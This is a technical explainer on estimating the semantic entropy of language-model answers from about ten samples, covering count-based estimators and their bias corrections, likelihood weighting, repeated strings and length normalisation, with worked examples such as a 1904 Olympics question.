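# Estimating semantic entropy from few samples: counting, likelihood weighting, missing-mass correction and Bayesian methods

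## What semantic entropy is and why it must be estimated

Semantic entropy measures how widely a large language model's answers to one question spread over different meanings. The model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so asking the same question twice can produce two different answers. Semantic entropy is low when only the wording changes. It is high when the claims themselves vary, which gives a reader reason to distrust them.

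*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure to tell when to trust a model's free-form answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Nature*) applied it to what the paper calls confabulations, which are wrong claims that change arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not.

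The link between spread and error is empirical. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from a 30-billion-parameter model on the TriviaQA dataset of trivia questions. They found an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model's main answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The link fails when a model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it every time. Its semantic entropy is then near zero, and a better estimate will not change that.

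### The definition

Given a question x, the model assigns a probability p(s|x) to every complete answer string s. This sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of the string's tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. The product includes the special token that ends the answer.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, give the cleanest statement of the rest. Let f be a function that takes each string to its meaning in the context of the question. Every string has exactly one meaning, so the probability of a meaning m is the sum over all the ways of wording it:

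p(m|x) = Σ p(s|x), summed over all strings s with f(s) = m

Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of that distribution over meanings:

SE(x) = −Σ p(m|x) log p(m|x), summed over all meanings m

Semantic entropy is in nats when computed with the natural logarithm (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero if every string the model can produce has the same meaning. With K possible meanings, it is highest when all are equally probable, and it then equals log K, which is 0.69 for two meanings and 1.61 for five.

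Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference between semantic and ordinary entropy with the question of France's capital. Suppose a model can give three answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy over strings and the entropy over meanings are both 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy drops to 0.33 because the first two strings have the same meaning, with a combined probability of 0.9.

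The phrase "the model's distribution" is ambiguous. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, distinguish the distribution that the model's token probabilities define from the one that a sampling procedure induces. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the token probabilities unchanged, but they also restricted each token draw to the 50 most probable tokens and, within those, to the smallest set holding 90% of the probability. Under such a cut-off, the chance of drawing a string is no longer the probability the unrestricted model gives it. Changing the temperature has a similar effect. Strictly, then, two studies with different settings estimate different quantities. The definition above is simplest to work with when the sampler draws from p(s|x) itself, at temperature 1 and with no cut-off, as the worked example below assumes.

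### Why nobody can compute the sum

Calculating p(s|x) for one given string takes little computation, and none extra if the model has just generated that string. But there are too many strings to do this for all of them. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can form about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, and answers are often longer than that. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish with negligible probability, but the model doesn't provide a list of the ones that matter, let alone one grouped by meaning. Calculating the probability of even a single meaning would require summing over every possible way of expressing it, which Kuhn and colleagues call intractable for free-form text. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) say the outer sum, over meanings, also has an intractable number of terms.

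The few most probable answers are not enough to estimate semantic entropy, because rare meanings contribute far more to it than their probability suggests. A meaning with probability 0.01 adds 0.046 nats to the sum, more than four times its probability, while one with probability 0.5 adds 0.35 nats. If a model puts 0.9 on one meaning and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over ten others, the ten rare meanings contribute 0.46 nats in total and the common one contributes 0.09, but a handful of samples will miss most of the rare ones.

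### From a sum to a sample

To estimate semantic entropy, one draws N answers independently from the model, groups them into clusters by meaning, and calculates an estimate from the clusters.

The usual way to group answers is a two-way entailment test. A second language model checks whether each of two answers, read as replies to the question, implies the other, and puts them in one cluster if both directions hold. The test makes mistakes (Kuhn and colleagues measured 92.7% agreement with hand labels on TriviaQA), but the estimators discussed below all treat its labels as correct.

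After grouping, the data consist of N records, each containing a string, its meaning and, where the provider reveals it, its sequence probability. An estimator is a rule for turning these records into one number. The discrete estimator uses only how often each meaning came up, while the likelihood-weighted estimator uses the sequence probabilities instead. Others add an allowance for meanings that never appeared, or average over all the distributions that could plausibly have produced the sample. All of them estimate the same quantity, SE(x). Ciosek and colleagues keep this quantity separate from the rules for estimating it, but elsewhere in the literature "semantic entropy" often refers to both.

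N is usually ten. Kuhn and colleagues chose ten in 2023 after trying up to 20 answers per question on CoQA, a set of conversational reading-comprehension questions, and finding no significant gain beyond ten. Farquhar and colleagues kept ten for their main experiments, and most later work followed. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, call ten the "typical" sample size, and Ilia and Aziz still used it in late 2026. Computation is a large part of the reason. Each extra answer requires a full run of the model, and grouping ten answers can require up to 45 pairwise comparisons. But the 2023 test only measured whether more answers improved error detection, and ten answers could be enough for that without being enough to estimate the entropy accurately.

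The *Nature* paper also added the count-only version of the measure, called discrete semantic entropy. At the time of the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 returned text without the probabilities needed to weight the clusters.

### Two ways to score an estimator

An estimator can be judged by how close it comes to the true entropy or by how well it helps find wrong answers, and each criterion has its own metric.

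For nearness to the truth, imagine drawing ten answers to the same question over and over and computing the estimate Ĥ each time. The bias is the average miss, E[Ĥ] − SE(x), and it is negative for an estimator that tends to come out too low. The variance is the scatter of the estimates around their own average, E[(Ĥ − E[Ĥ])²]. The mean squared error combines them:

MSE = E[(Ĥ − SE(x))²] = bias² + variance

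The square root of the mean squared error is in nats. Suppose the true entropy is 1.5 nats. An estimator that averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a mean squared error of 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. One that averages exactly 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25, so the biased estimator is better on this measure. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, point out that no unbiased entropy estimator exists in general. In their simulations of ten draws from distributions with more than ten categories, the estimators with the least bias tended to have the most variance.

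In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the distribution and so knows its entropy, but the true entropy of a real model's answers is unknown. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues therefore draw 100 answers per question, compute the likelihood-weighted estimate from all of them, and use it as the reference value for judging estimates from ten answers. They show that each further batch of ten adds little new information well before the hundredth answer, which makes the reference value reasonable, though it is still an estimate from a finite sample. They also observe that likelihood weighting tends to underestimate entropy at smaller sample sizes, so the reference value is probably a little too low, if anything, and makes other estimators' underestimates look smaller than they are.

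The standard measure of how well an uncertainty score detects wrong answers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and found that about 60% use it. The experimenter has the model give one main answer to each of a set of questions with known answers, usually at a low temperature, which favours the most probable wording. The experimenter then marks each answer right or wrong and computes an uncertainty score for each question. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (Kuhn and colleagues swap "correct" and "incorrect" in their definition, evidently by mistake.) Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations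 of task and model, and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An estimator that returned half the true entropy for every question would have a large mean squared error but the same AUROC as the true entropy. A more accurate estimate therefore improves error detection only if it also improves the ranking of questions.

### What the provider reveals

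The estimators a user can apply depend on what the model's provider returns along with the text. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three levels of access: black-box, where the user gets only text; gray-box, where the user also gets signals such as token probabilities; and white-box, where the user can read the model's internal states and parameters. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) instead uses two levels and counts token probabilities as white-box. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues likewise use "white-box" for semantic entropy computed from sequence probabilities.

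Which estimators can be used depends on whether token probabilities are available along with the text. With black-box access, the data are only the sampled strings and their meanings, which are enough for counting and for corrections based on counts, but not for methods that use sequence probabilities. None of the estimators considered below needs the model's internal states.

### Ten answers to one question

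An invented example makes the estimators easier to compare. Someone asks a model, "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?" and draws ten answers. The answers have five distinct meanings, which appear 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times.

| Meaning | Answer string | Sequence probability | Times drawn | Count for the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: St. Louis | "St. Louis" | 0.20 | 3 | 5 |
| | "It was St. Louis." | 0.12 | 2 | |
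| B: London | "London" | 0.08 | 1 | 2 |
| | "The host was London." | 0.03 | 1 | |
| C: Chicago | "Chicago" | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| D: Paris | "Paris" | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| E: Athens | "Athens" | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

A user with black-box access sees everything in the table except the sequence probabilities. To that user, Chicago, Paris and Athens look alike because each appeared once, even though the model gives the string "Chicago" five times the probability of "Athens". A string with probability 0.01 has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in ten draws, so another ten draws might well replace it with a different unlikely city or one more "St. Louis". The true semantic entropy for the question is unknown, as it would be with a real model.

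## Counting answers per meaning

The discrete estimator treats the share of sampled answers with a given meaning as if it were that meaning's probability. If N answers fall into k clusters, with n_i answers in cluster i, the estimate is

Ĥ = −Σ (n_i/N) log(n_i/N), summed over the k observed clusters

Statisticians call this the plug-in estimator, because it plugs observed frequencies into the entropy formula.

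In the Olympics example the shares are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. St. Louis contributes 0.35 nats to the sum, London contributes 0.32, and Chicago, Paris and Athens contribute 0.23 each. The total is 1.36 nats, and just over half of it comes from the three singletons, the meanings that appeared exactly once.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

The observed share of each meaning is correct on average, but the entropy computed from those shares is too low on average. Suppose a model's answers have two equally likely meanings, so the true entropy is 0.69, and someone draws two answers. Half the time the answers differ in meaning and the estimate is 0.69. Otherwise they agree and the estimate is 0. The average estimate is 0.35, because no sample gives an estimate above the true value to offset the zeros.

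The same thing happens with any number of meanings and answers. Let p be the true probability of one meaning, p̂ its observed share, and φ(p) = −p log p its contribution to the entropy. The function φ is concave, which means that its graph bends downwards and a straight line between two points on it lies below the curve. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average:

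E[φ(p̂)] ≤ φ(E[p̂]) = φ(p)

Summing over all meanings gives E[Ĥ] ≤ SE(x). Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) give this proof in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*. Paninski (2003) adds in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* that the two sides are equal only if a single meaning has all the probability, and that otherwise the bias shrinks with every additional answer.

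A second-order expansion shows roughly how large the bias is. Near the true probability,

φ(p̂) ≈ φ(p) + φ′(p)(p̂ − p) + ½ φ″(p)(p̂ − p)²

Now average over samples. The middle term disappears, because p̂ equals p on average. In the last term, φ″(p) is −1/p and the average of (p̂ − p)² is the variance of an observed share, p(1 − p)/N. Their product, halved, is −(1 − p)/(2N). The probabilities of all K possible meanings add up to one, so summing this over the meanings gives

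bias ≈ −(K − 1)/(2N)

The individual probabilities cancel, so the bias depends only on the number of possible meanings and the number of answers. Doubling the number of answers halves the bias.

When the distribution over meanings is known, we can compute the expected estimate exactly, because the count of each meaning follows a binomial distribution. The table shows the expected estimate for ten equally likely meanings, whose true entropy is log 10, or 2.30 nats.

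| Answers drawn | Expected estimate | Exact bias | −(K − 1)/(2N) | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.35 | −0.95 | −0.90 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.77 | −0.53 | −0.45 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 2.04 | −0.26 | −0.23 | 2.30 |

With ten answers, the estimate is too low by almost a quarter of the entropy on average. Reducing the bias to 0.05 nats would take about 90 answers. McCabe and colleagues also measured an underestimate in real language models.

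The approximation works well here because K is not much larger than N and no meaning is especially rare. Paninski proves that it becomes exact as the expected count of the rarest meaning grows large. Otherwise it can be far off. The earlier model that puts 0.9 on one meaning and 0.01 on each of ten others has a true entropy of 0.56. Ten answers give 0.31 on average, a bias of −0.24, but the formula predicts −0.50. It assigns each rare meaning a loss of about 0.050 nats, which is more than the estimator can lose on it, because a rare meaning contributes only 0.046 nats to the true entropy.

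The estimate also cannot exceed log N, the value it takes when all N answers have different meanings. If the number of possible meanings, K, is smaller than N, the limit is log K, which is why the limit stays at 2.30 for twenty answers in the table. A model with fifty equally likely meanings has a semantic entropy of 3.91 nats, but no sample of ten answers can produce an estimate above 2.30. The limit is even lower in some published uses. Farquhar and colleagues checked claims in biographies written by GPT-4 by computing discrete semantic entropy from three new answers to each question plus the original claim. With four items, the estimate can take only five values: 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 and 1.39.

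Because the bias depends on N, estimates from different numbers of answers are not comparable. Moscoso del Prado Martín (2024), in *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora*, describes the same problem in research on how people's grammar changes with age. Some age groups talk less than others, so a difference in estimated diversity may reflect only the amount of recorded speech. In the table, the semantic entropy estimate for the same distribution is 1.35 with five answers and 2.04 with twenty. A threshold tuned on twenty answers per question will therefore flag too few questions if the system later draws five.

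### Scatter and false zeros

A single answer can change the estimate noticeably. If the model had answered "St. Louis" a sixth time instead of "Athens", the estimate for the Olympics question would have been 1.09 rather than 1.36.

For large N, the variance of the estimate is approximately the variance of −log p(m|x) across answers, divided by N. Suppose the true probabilities of the five cities equal the observed shares, so the true entropy is 1.36. Estimates from new samples of ten answers would then average 1.13, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 by this formula. Bias and variance would contribute about equally to the mean squared error.

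When there are many more possible meanings than answers, most of the error is bias. Paninski plots the estimates for 500 equally likely outcomes and sample sizes from 10 to 1,000. The scatter is small at every size, but the bias shrinks slowly as the sample grows. The usual error bars are misleading here because they reflect only the scatter. If a second batch of ten answers gives nearly the same estimate as the first, that is little evidence that either estimate is close to the truth.

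The estimate is zero if all the answers in the sample have the same meaning. That can easily happen when the true entropy is well above zero. If one meaning has probability 0.8, the chance that all N answers have that meaning is 0.8^N, which is 0.33 for five answers, 0.11 for ten and 0.01 for twenty. The true entropy in this case is 0.50 nats if a single other meaning has the remaining 0.2, and higher if several meanings share it. If ten meanings share it equally, the true entropy is 0.96 nats.

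Ten unanimous answers are therefore weaker evidence than they look. A model whose main meaning has a probability of only 0.74 gives ten matching answers about 5% of the time, even though its semantic entropy is at least 0.57. Questions with these false zeros get the same estimate as questions on which the model really has only one answer, which affects error detection.

### The Miller-Madow correction

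The oldest remedy is to add the leading bias term back:

Ĥ_MM = Ĥ + (K − 1)/(2N)

This correction requires K, the number of possible meanings, which a user of a language model does not know. Paninski and other statisticians substitute k, the number of meanings in the sample. The Olympics sample has five meanings, so the correction is 4/20 = 0.20 and the estimate rises from 1.36 to 1.56.

Substituting k for K works worst when the correction matters most, because a small sample from a model with many possible meanings misses most of them, leaving k far below K. And since k can't exceed N, the correction is always less than half a nat, however large the bias. With fifty equally likely meanings and ten answers, the discrete estimate is 1.73 nats too low on average, and the correction adds back only 0.41 nats. Samples often miss meanings even when there are only a few. McCabe and colleagues consider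 a model in which a meaning's probability is inversely proportional to its rank, and calculate that ten answers should be expected to miss at least one meaning if there are more than four.

Knowing K would not solve the problem either. With K = 50 and N = 10, the correction would be 2.45 nats and the average estimate would be 4.63, which exceeds the maximum entropy for fifty meanings, log 50 = 3.91. The formula comes from an expansion that assumes observed shares are close to true probabilities, which is impossible with ten answers and fifty meanings. Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, tested the version that uses the number of observed categories in place of K. They simulated distributions over 1,000 categories, with 10 to 10,000 draws, and found the correction "not particularly effective".

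### Three other corrections

The jackknife estimates the bias from the sample itself and does not need K. It recomputes the discrete estimate N times, leaving out a different answer each time. If the bias is proportional to 1/N, the drop from N answers to N − 1 reveals how large it is, and the following combination cancels it:

Ĥ_J = N Ĥ − (N − 1) × (average of the leave-one-out estimates)

In the Olympics example, the leave-one-out estimates average 1.319, so the jackknife estimate is 10 × 1.359 − 9 × 1.319 = 1.72. Like Miller-Madow, the jackknife fails when the bias does not follow the 1/N pattern. Paninski shows that when the number of equally likely outcomes far exceeds the number of draws, Miller-Madow recovers about half a nat of the missing entropy and the jackknife about one nat, while the missing entropy can be arbitrarily large.

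The discrete estimate equals log N − (1/N) Σ n_i log n_i. The Grassberger estimator, from *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings*, replaces log n_i with a number G(n_i) that makes the average error much smaller. Singletons change the most. Log 1 is 0 but G(1) is −1.27, so each singleton in a sample of ten raises the estimate by 0.13 nats. Larger counts change less, with G(2) = 0.73 in place of 0.69 and G(5) = 1.40 in place of 1.61. The Olympics estimate becomes 1.84. The derivation assumes many draws over outcomes that all have small probabilities, which does not describe a question with one dominant answer. A finite-sample adjustment is available and changes the result here by less than 0.01. The remaining bias is small unless the average number of draws per possible outcome is far below one. The Grassberger estimate varies more from sample to sample than the discrete estimate because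 it depends so much on the singletons. For example, changing "Athens" to a sixth "St. Louis" lowers the discrete estimate by 0.27 and the Grassberger estimate by 0.51.

James-Stein shrinkage corrects the probabilities before computing the entropy. Hausser and Strimmer replace each observed share p̂ with a weighted average of p̂ and 1/K, the share it would have if all K meanings were equally likely:

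λ/K + (1 − λ)p̂

A formula sets the weight λ from the data, and λ is larger when the observed shares are noisy or already close to even. Each meaning that never appeared receives a probability of λ/K instead of zero, so the method needs a value for K. With only ten answers, that value changes the estimate considerably. For the Olympics example, the estimate is 1.57 if K is 5, 1.94 if K is 10 and 2.19 if K is 20. Hausser and Strimmer report that the method seems robust to an overestimate of K, based on simulations in which half of the 1,000 assumed categories were impossible. Those simulations overestimated K by a factor of two, but a guess at how many different answers a language model might give could be off by much more.

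The next table shows estimates from samples of ten answers, using the estimators that do not require K. The last two columns show exact averages over all possible samples.

| Estimator | Olympics example | Ten equally likely meanings (true value 2.30) | Fifty equally likely meanings (true value 3.91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 1.36 | 1.77 | 2.18 |
| Miller-Madow, observed meanings | 1.56 | 2.05 | 2.59 |
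| Jackknife | 1.72 | 2.26 | 3.01 |
| Grassberger | 1.84 | 2.31 | 3.24 |

The jackknife and Grassberger estimators remove nearly all the bias when there are ten equally likely meanings, but when there are fifty, even the better of the two is 0.67 nats too low. The table leaves out scatter, so it does not show which estimator has the smallest mean squared error.

None of the four corrections repairs a false zero, because they all infer hidden variety from variety in the sample. If all ten answers have the same meaning, Miller-Madow with the observed count adds nothing, and every leave-one-out estimate is zero. Grassberger's formula also gives zero once it includes the finite-sample adjustment. The shrinkage weight λ is zero too, because its formula treats a unanimous sample as free of noise.

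### No estimator is unbiased for every distribution

Paninski proves that the bias cannot be removed completely. Suppose there are two possible meanings with probabilities p and 1 − p, and someone draws two answers. Any estimator assigns a number to each of the four possible samples, which have probabilities p², p(1 − p), p(1 − p) and (1 − p)². Its expected value is the sum of those numbers weighted by these probabilities, which is a polynomial in p. More answers give a polynomial of higher degree, and more meanings give one in several variables. Entropy contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so no estimator's expected value can equal it for every distribution.

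An estimator can come close to zero bias, but the polynomial must then follow the entropy curve very closely, including near p = 0, where the curve becomes infinitely steep. Paninski finds that this requires large coefficients of alternating sign, which make the estimate very sensitive to small changes in the counts. Paninski therefore proposes an estimator that minimises an upper bound on squared bias and variance together. This estimator also requires knowing the number of possible outcomes.

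The proof assumes that the number of answers is fixed in advance. Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann (2014), in *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number*, drop that assumption and obtain estimators with no bias at all. In one of them, the user draws a first answer and then keeps drawing until its meaning comes up again. If that takes T further draws, the estimate is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1)

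or zero if T is 1. When the first meaning has probability p, this sum averages exactly −log p, and averaging over possible first meanings gives the entropy. But the waiting time has no upper limit. T averages K, so a model with 200 possible meanings would need about 200 further draws for a single estimate, and Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann acknowledge that one such estimate is too noisy to use. Averaging several estimates reduces the noise, but the number of answers required remains unpredictable. For someone with a budget of ten answers, Paninski's result stands.

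### Comparisons on linguistic distributions

Arora and colleagues compared the discrete estimator with six alternatives on language data: Miller-Madow, the jackknife, Horvitz-Thompson, Chao-Shen, and two Bayesian estimators, Wolpert-Wolf and Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek (NSB). Horvitz-Thompson divides each outcome's contribution by the estimated chance of seeing that outcome at all. Chao-Shen combines this with an estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of unseen outcomes.

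The main experiment used word frequencies in English, German, Dutch, Mongolian and Tagalog as the true distributions and drew samples of 100 to 100,000 words. Horvitz-Thompson was generally the most accurate below about 2,000 words, but it overestimated entropy in larger samples and eventually had a larger bias than the discrete estimator. NSB was usually the most accurate for larger samples, and Chao-Shen was nearly as accurate. Every alternative except Horvitz-Thompson had a lower mean squared error than the discrete estimator at every sample size.

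Arora and colleagues also showed that the bias can distort research findings. An earlier study had used mutual information, the difference between two entropies, to measure how strongly the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns is associated with the adjectives that modify them. Biases in the two entropies need not cancel, because the second is conditional and each of its parts is estimated from fewer observations. Replacing the discrete estimator with NSB reduced the association from 20.0% to 11.4% of its possible maximum in Italian and from 27.6% to 14.2% in Portuguese. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages tested.

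Word distributions have thousands of outcomes, and the samples were much larger than ten, so these results are little help in choosing an estimator for semantic entropy. A simulation in the paper's appendix is more relevant. For each of several values of K, the number of possible outcomes, Arora and colleagues generated 1,000 random distributions, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely, and drew samples of various sizes. With ten draws, the estimator with the lowest mean squared error was Wolpert-Wolf for K = 2, Miller-Madow for K = 5, the jackknife for K = 10, and Chao-Shen for K = 100 and K = 1,000. They conclude that the discrete estimator is never the best choice, although it was best in one case, K = 10 with 10,000 draws, where all the estimators are nearly exact. The best estimator at ten draws depended on K, and a user estimating semantic entropy does not know the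 number of possible meanings.

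## Weighting meanings by sequence probability

Counting treats the singletons in the Olympics example alike, but token probabilities, when available, can distinguish them. The usual method adds up the sequence probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster and computes an entropy from the sums.

Published formulas and code differ in how they compute entropy from the sums, whether they count a repeated string once or every time, and whether they adjust for answer length. On the same ten answers, these choices give results from 0.67 to 2.97 nats, compared with a discrete estimate of 1.36.

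### The 2023 average of log probabilities

Semantic entropy is the average of −log p(m|x) over answers drawn from the model. If someone knew the probability of every meaning, they could draw N answers, look up the probability of each answer's meaning and average the negative logarithms. This is Monte Carlo integration, and it would give an unbiased estimate at any sample size. (Paninski's impossibility proof does not apply, because it concerns estimators that see only counts.)

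The formula that Kuhn and colleagues printed in 2023 looks similar, but it averages over clusters instead of answers:

SE(x) ≈ −(1/k) Σ log p(C_i|x), summed over the k observed clusters

A cluster with nine answers therefore has the same weight as a cluster with one. Kuhn and colleagues mistakenly call the formula unbiased. In their own example, a model puts 0.9 on Paris and 0.1 on London, so the true entropy is 0.33. When the sample contains both meanings, the formula gives (0.11 + 2.30)/2 = 1.20, although no distribution over two meanings can have an entropy above 0.69. The average over samples of ten answers is 0.82, and it approaches 1.20 as the sample size grows.

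That calculation assumes that the cluster probabilities are known. In practice, the sampled strings supply only part of each cluster's probability, since the model could have worded the same meaning in other ways. When the sum is too small, its negative logarithm is too large, which pushes the entropy estimate up even if one correctly averages over answers. In the Olympics example, the probabilities of the distinct strings add up to 0.32 for St. Louis, 0.11 for London, 0.05 for Chicago, 0.02 for Paris and 0.01 for Athens. Averaging the negative logarithms over the five clusters gives 2.97, and averaging over the ten answers gives 2.16.

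The cluster average also appears in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), which reports an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA for Llama 2 models fine-tuned with human feedback, against 0.82 for an entropy that ignores meaning. A poor estimate of entropy can still be a useful score because it tends to be higher when the samples contain more meanings, and rarer ones.

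Code does not always follow the printed formula. In the open-source Python library LM-Polygraph, the default "mean" option averages over answers rather than clusters (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*). The documentation attributes this option to the 2023 paper. Because it averages over answers, it reproduces the discrete estimate exactly when a user replaces the probabilities with observed frequencies.

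The library also has a "direct" option, which the documentation attributes to a 2024 paper. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* criticises the 2023 paper for introducing semantic entropy "without proper theoretical grounding" and derives estimators from the theory of uncertainty in classification. As coded, "direct" adds −p log p once for every answer instead of once for every cluster, so the result grows with the sample. With two equally likely meanings, each with a single wording, and the library set to ignore repeats, ten answers give 3.47 and twenty give 6.93, while the true entropy is 0.69. Scores from different numbers of answers are therefore not comparable, and none is an entropy in nats.

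### The 2024 rescaled sum

Farquhar and colleagues replaced the average with the entropy formula itself. Let q_i be the summed sequence probability of the sampled answers in cluster i. Dividing by the total turns these sums into shares that add up to one, and the estimate is the entropy of the shares:

P_i = q_i / Σ q_j

Ĥ = −Σ P_i log P_i, summed over the k observed clusters

This is the likelihood-weighted estimator, which most later papers call semantic entropy when token probabilities are available. Nikitin and colleagues and McCabe and colleagues restate it, as does CVS Health's *Semantic Negentropy (Token-Probability-Based)*, the documentation of a software tool that converts the entropy into a confidence score.

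In the Olympics example, the distinct strings have a total probability of 0.51. Dividing each meaning's probability by this total gives St. Louis a share of 0.63, London 0.22, Chicago 0.10, Paris 0.04 and Athens 0.02. The entropy of these shares is 1.06. This is lower than the discrete estimate of 1.36, mainly because Paris and Athens no longer count for a tenth each.

Farquhar and colleagues call the method "Rao-Blackwellized" Monte Carlo integration. Under the Rao-Blackwell theorem, replacing a random quantity in an estimate with its conditional average leaves the bias unchanged and never increases the variance. The method is analogous in that it replaces random counts with known probabilities, but the rescaled shares are not conditional averages of the counts, so the theorem does not guarantee that weighting improves on counting. For example, if ten answers are ten different strings, each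 has a count of one whatever its probability, but their shares can differ enormously.

### Repeated strings

The ten Olympics answers include "St. Louis" three times and "It was St. Louis." twice. If every draw counts, including repeats, the sum for St. Louis is 3 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.12 = 0.84 instead of 0.32. The other sums stay the same, so the total becomes 1.03 and St. Louis gets a share of 0.82. The estimate falls from 1.06 to 0.67.

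Counting every draw is wrong because it uses each string's probability twice. A likely string appears more often, and each appearance carries more weight. In a large sample, a string's total weight is therefore roughly proportional to the square of its probability. In the earlier example with "Paris" at 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1, the squares are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01. The estimate approaches 0.11 as the sample grows, while the true value is 0.33. Counting each distinct string once gives the true value as soon as all three have appeared.

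Sources differ on whether a repeated string counts once or every time it is drawn. Ciosek and colleagues write the sum over a set of strings, so repeats have no effect, while McCabe and colleagues write it over all sampled passages, so each repeat adds to the sum. LM-Polygraph counts every draw unless the user turns on an option to use unique responses. Farquhar and colleagues do not address repeats in their formula, but they state that the discrete estimate converges to the weighted one as the number of answers grows, which is true only if each distinct string counts once, at its actual sequence probability.

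Repeats are common when answers are a word or two long, and rarer when the model writes whole sentences. If all ten strings differ, the two rules agree. The way an experiment draws its samples can also create repeats. Ciosek and colleagues stored 100 answers per question and drew smaller samples from them with replacement, so a sample of ten has about a 37% chance of including the same stored answer more than once.

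### What rescaling throws away

Before rescaling, the sums show how much probability the sample missed. A total of 0.51 means that the model would give some other string almost half the time. Dividing by 0.51 removes this information, so the same proportions would give the same estimate if the total were 0.99 or 0.05. In effect, rescaling assumes that the unsampled strings are spread over the observed meanings in the same proportions as the sampled ones, and that no other meaning exists. Some methods use the leftover 0.49 in the estimate.

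With a single answer, the share after rescaling is always one, so the estimate is zero whether the model gave the string a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. When Ciosek and colleagues tested the estimator with one answer per question, its AUROC was exactly 0.500 for all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Probabilities still carry information about errors, since the log-probability of one low-temperature answer, used as a score by itself, had an AUROC between 0.583 and 0.698 on the same data.

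When all ten answers share a meaning, rescaling also gives zero, as counting does, so weighting corrects none of the false zeros. The estimate also cannot exceed log k, where k is the number of meanings in the sample.

The table shows how this affects the bias. It gives exact average estimates from ten answers, assuming that each meaning has a single wording and that the sequence probabilities are correct.

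| Distribution over meanings | True entropy | Counting | Weighted, each string once | Weighted, every draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, equally likely | 2.30 | 1.77 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Fifty, equally likely | 3.91 | 2.18 | 2.21 | 2.18 |
| One at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| One at 0.9, ten at 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

When meanings are equally likely, weighting every draw is the same as counting, and weighting each string once is only slightly better. Neither method corrects for meanings that never appeared in the sample.

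In the last row, weighting has a root mean squared error of 0.50 nats, against 0.38 for counting, even though its estimates vary less from sample to sample. A sample of ten usually contains at most two of the ten rare meanings. When one appears, counting gives it a share of 0.1, ten times its true probability. That share equals the combined probability of all ten rare meanings, so it partly makes up for the nine that are missing. Weighting gives the meaning roughly its true probability of 0.01 and makes no allowance for the others.

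Weighting works best when the sample contains every string that matters. In the third row, it gives exactly 0.33 whenever both meanings appear, and zero otherwise. Counting is closer on average, but it varies even among samples that contain both meanings. The root mean squared error is 0.19 for weighting each string once and 0.22 for counting. Weighting therefore removes some of the noise in the counts, which helps most for questions with a few short possible answers.

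### Length normalisation

Sequence probabilities shrink roughly exponentially as answers get longer. A twenty-token sentence may have a probability of one in a million even if nearly all of the model's answers would state the same fact. If a sample contains short and long answers, the short ones can get nearly all the weight.

Many implementations therefore replace the sequence probability of an answer with L tokens by

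exp((1/L) Σ log p(token)) = p(s|x)^(1/L)

This is the exponential of the mean token log-probability, or equivalently the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues use it in their main method. CVS Health's software documentation page *Semantic Entropy* lists it as the default and recommends it when users expect longer responses.

The support for length normalisation is mostly empirical. Kuhn and colleagues interpret it as assuming that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. They consider this approximately valid in some settings but doubtful in others, such as TriviaQA, where the reference answers are short and a long answer may be a sign that the model is unsure. Farquhar and colleagues report that normalisation helped in their preliminary experiments, but acknowledge it has "little theoretical justification".

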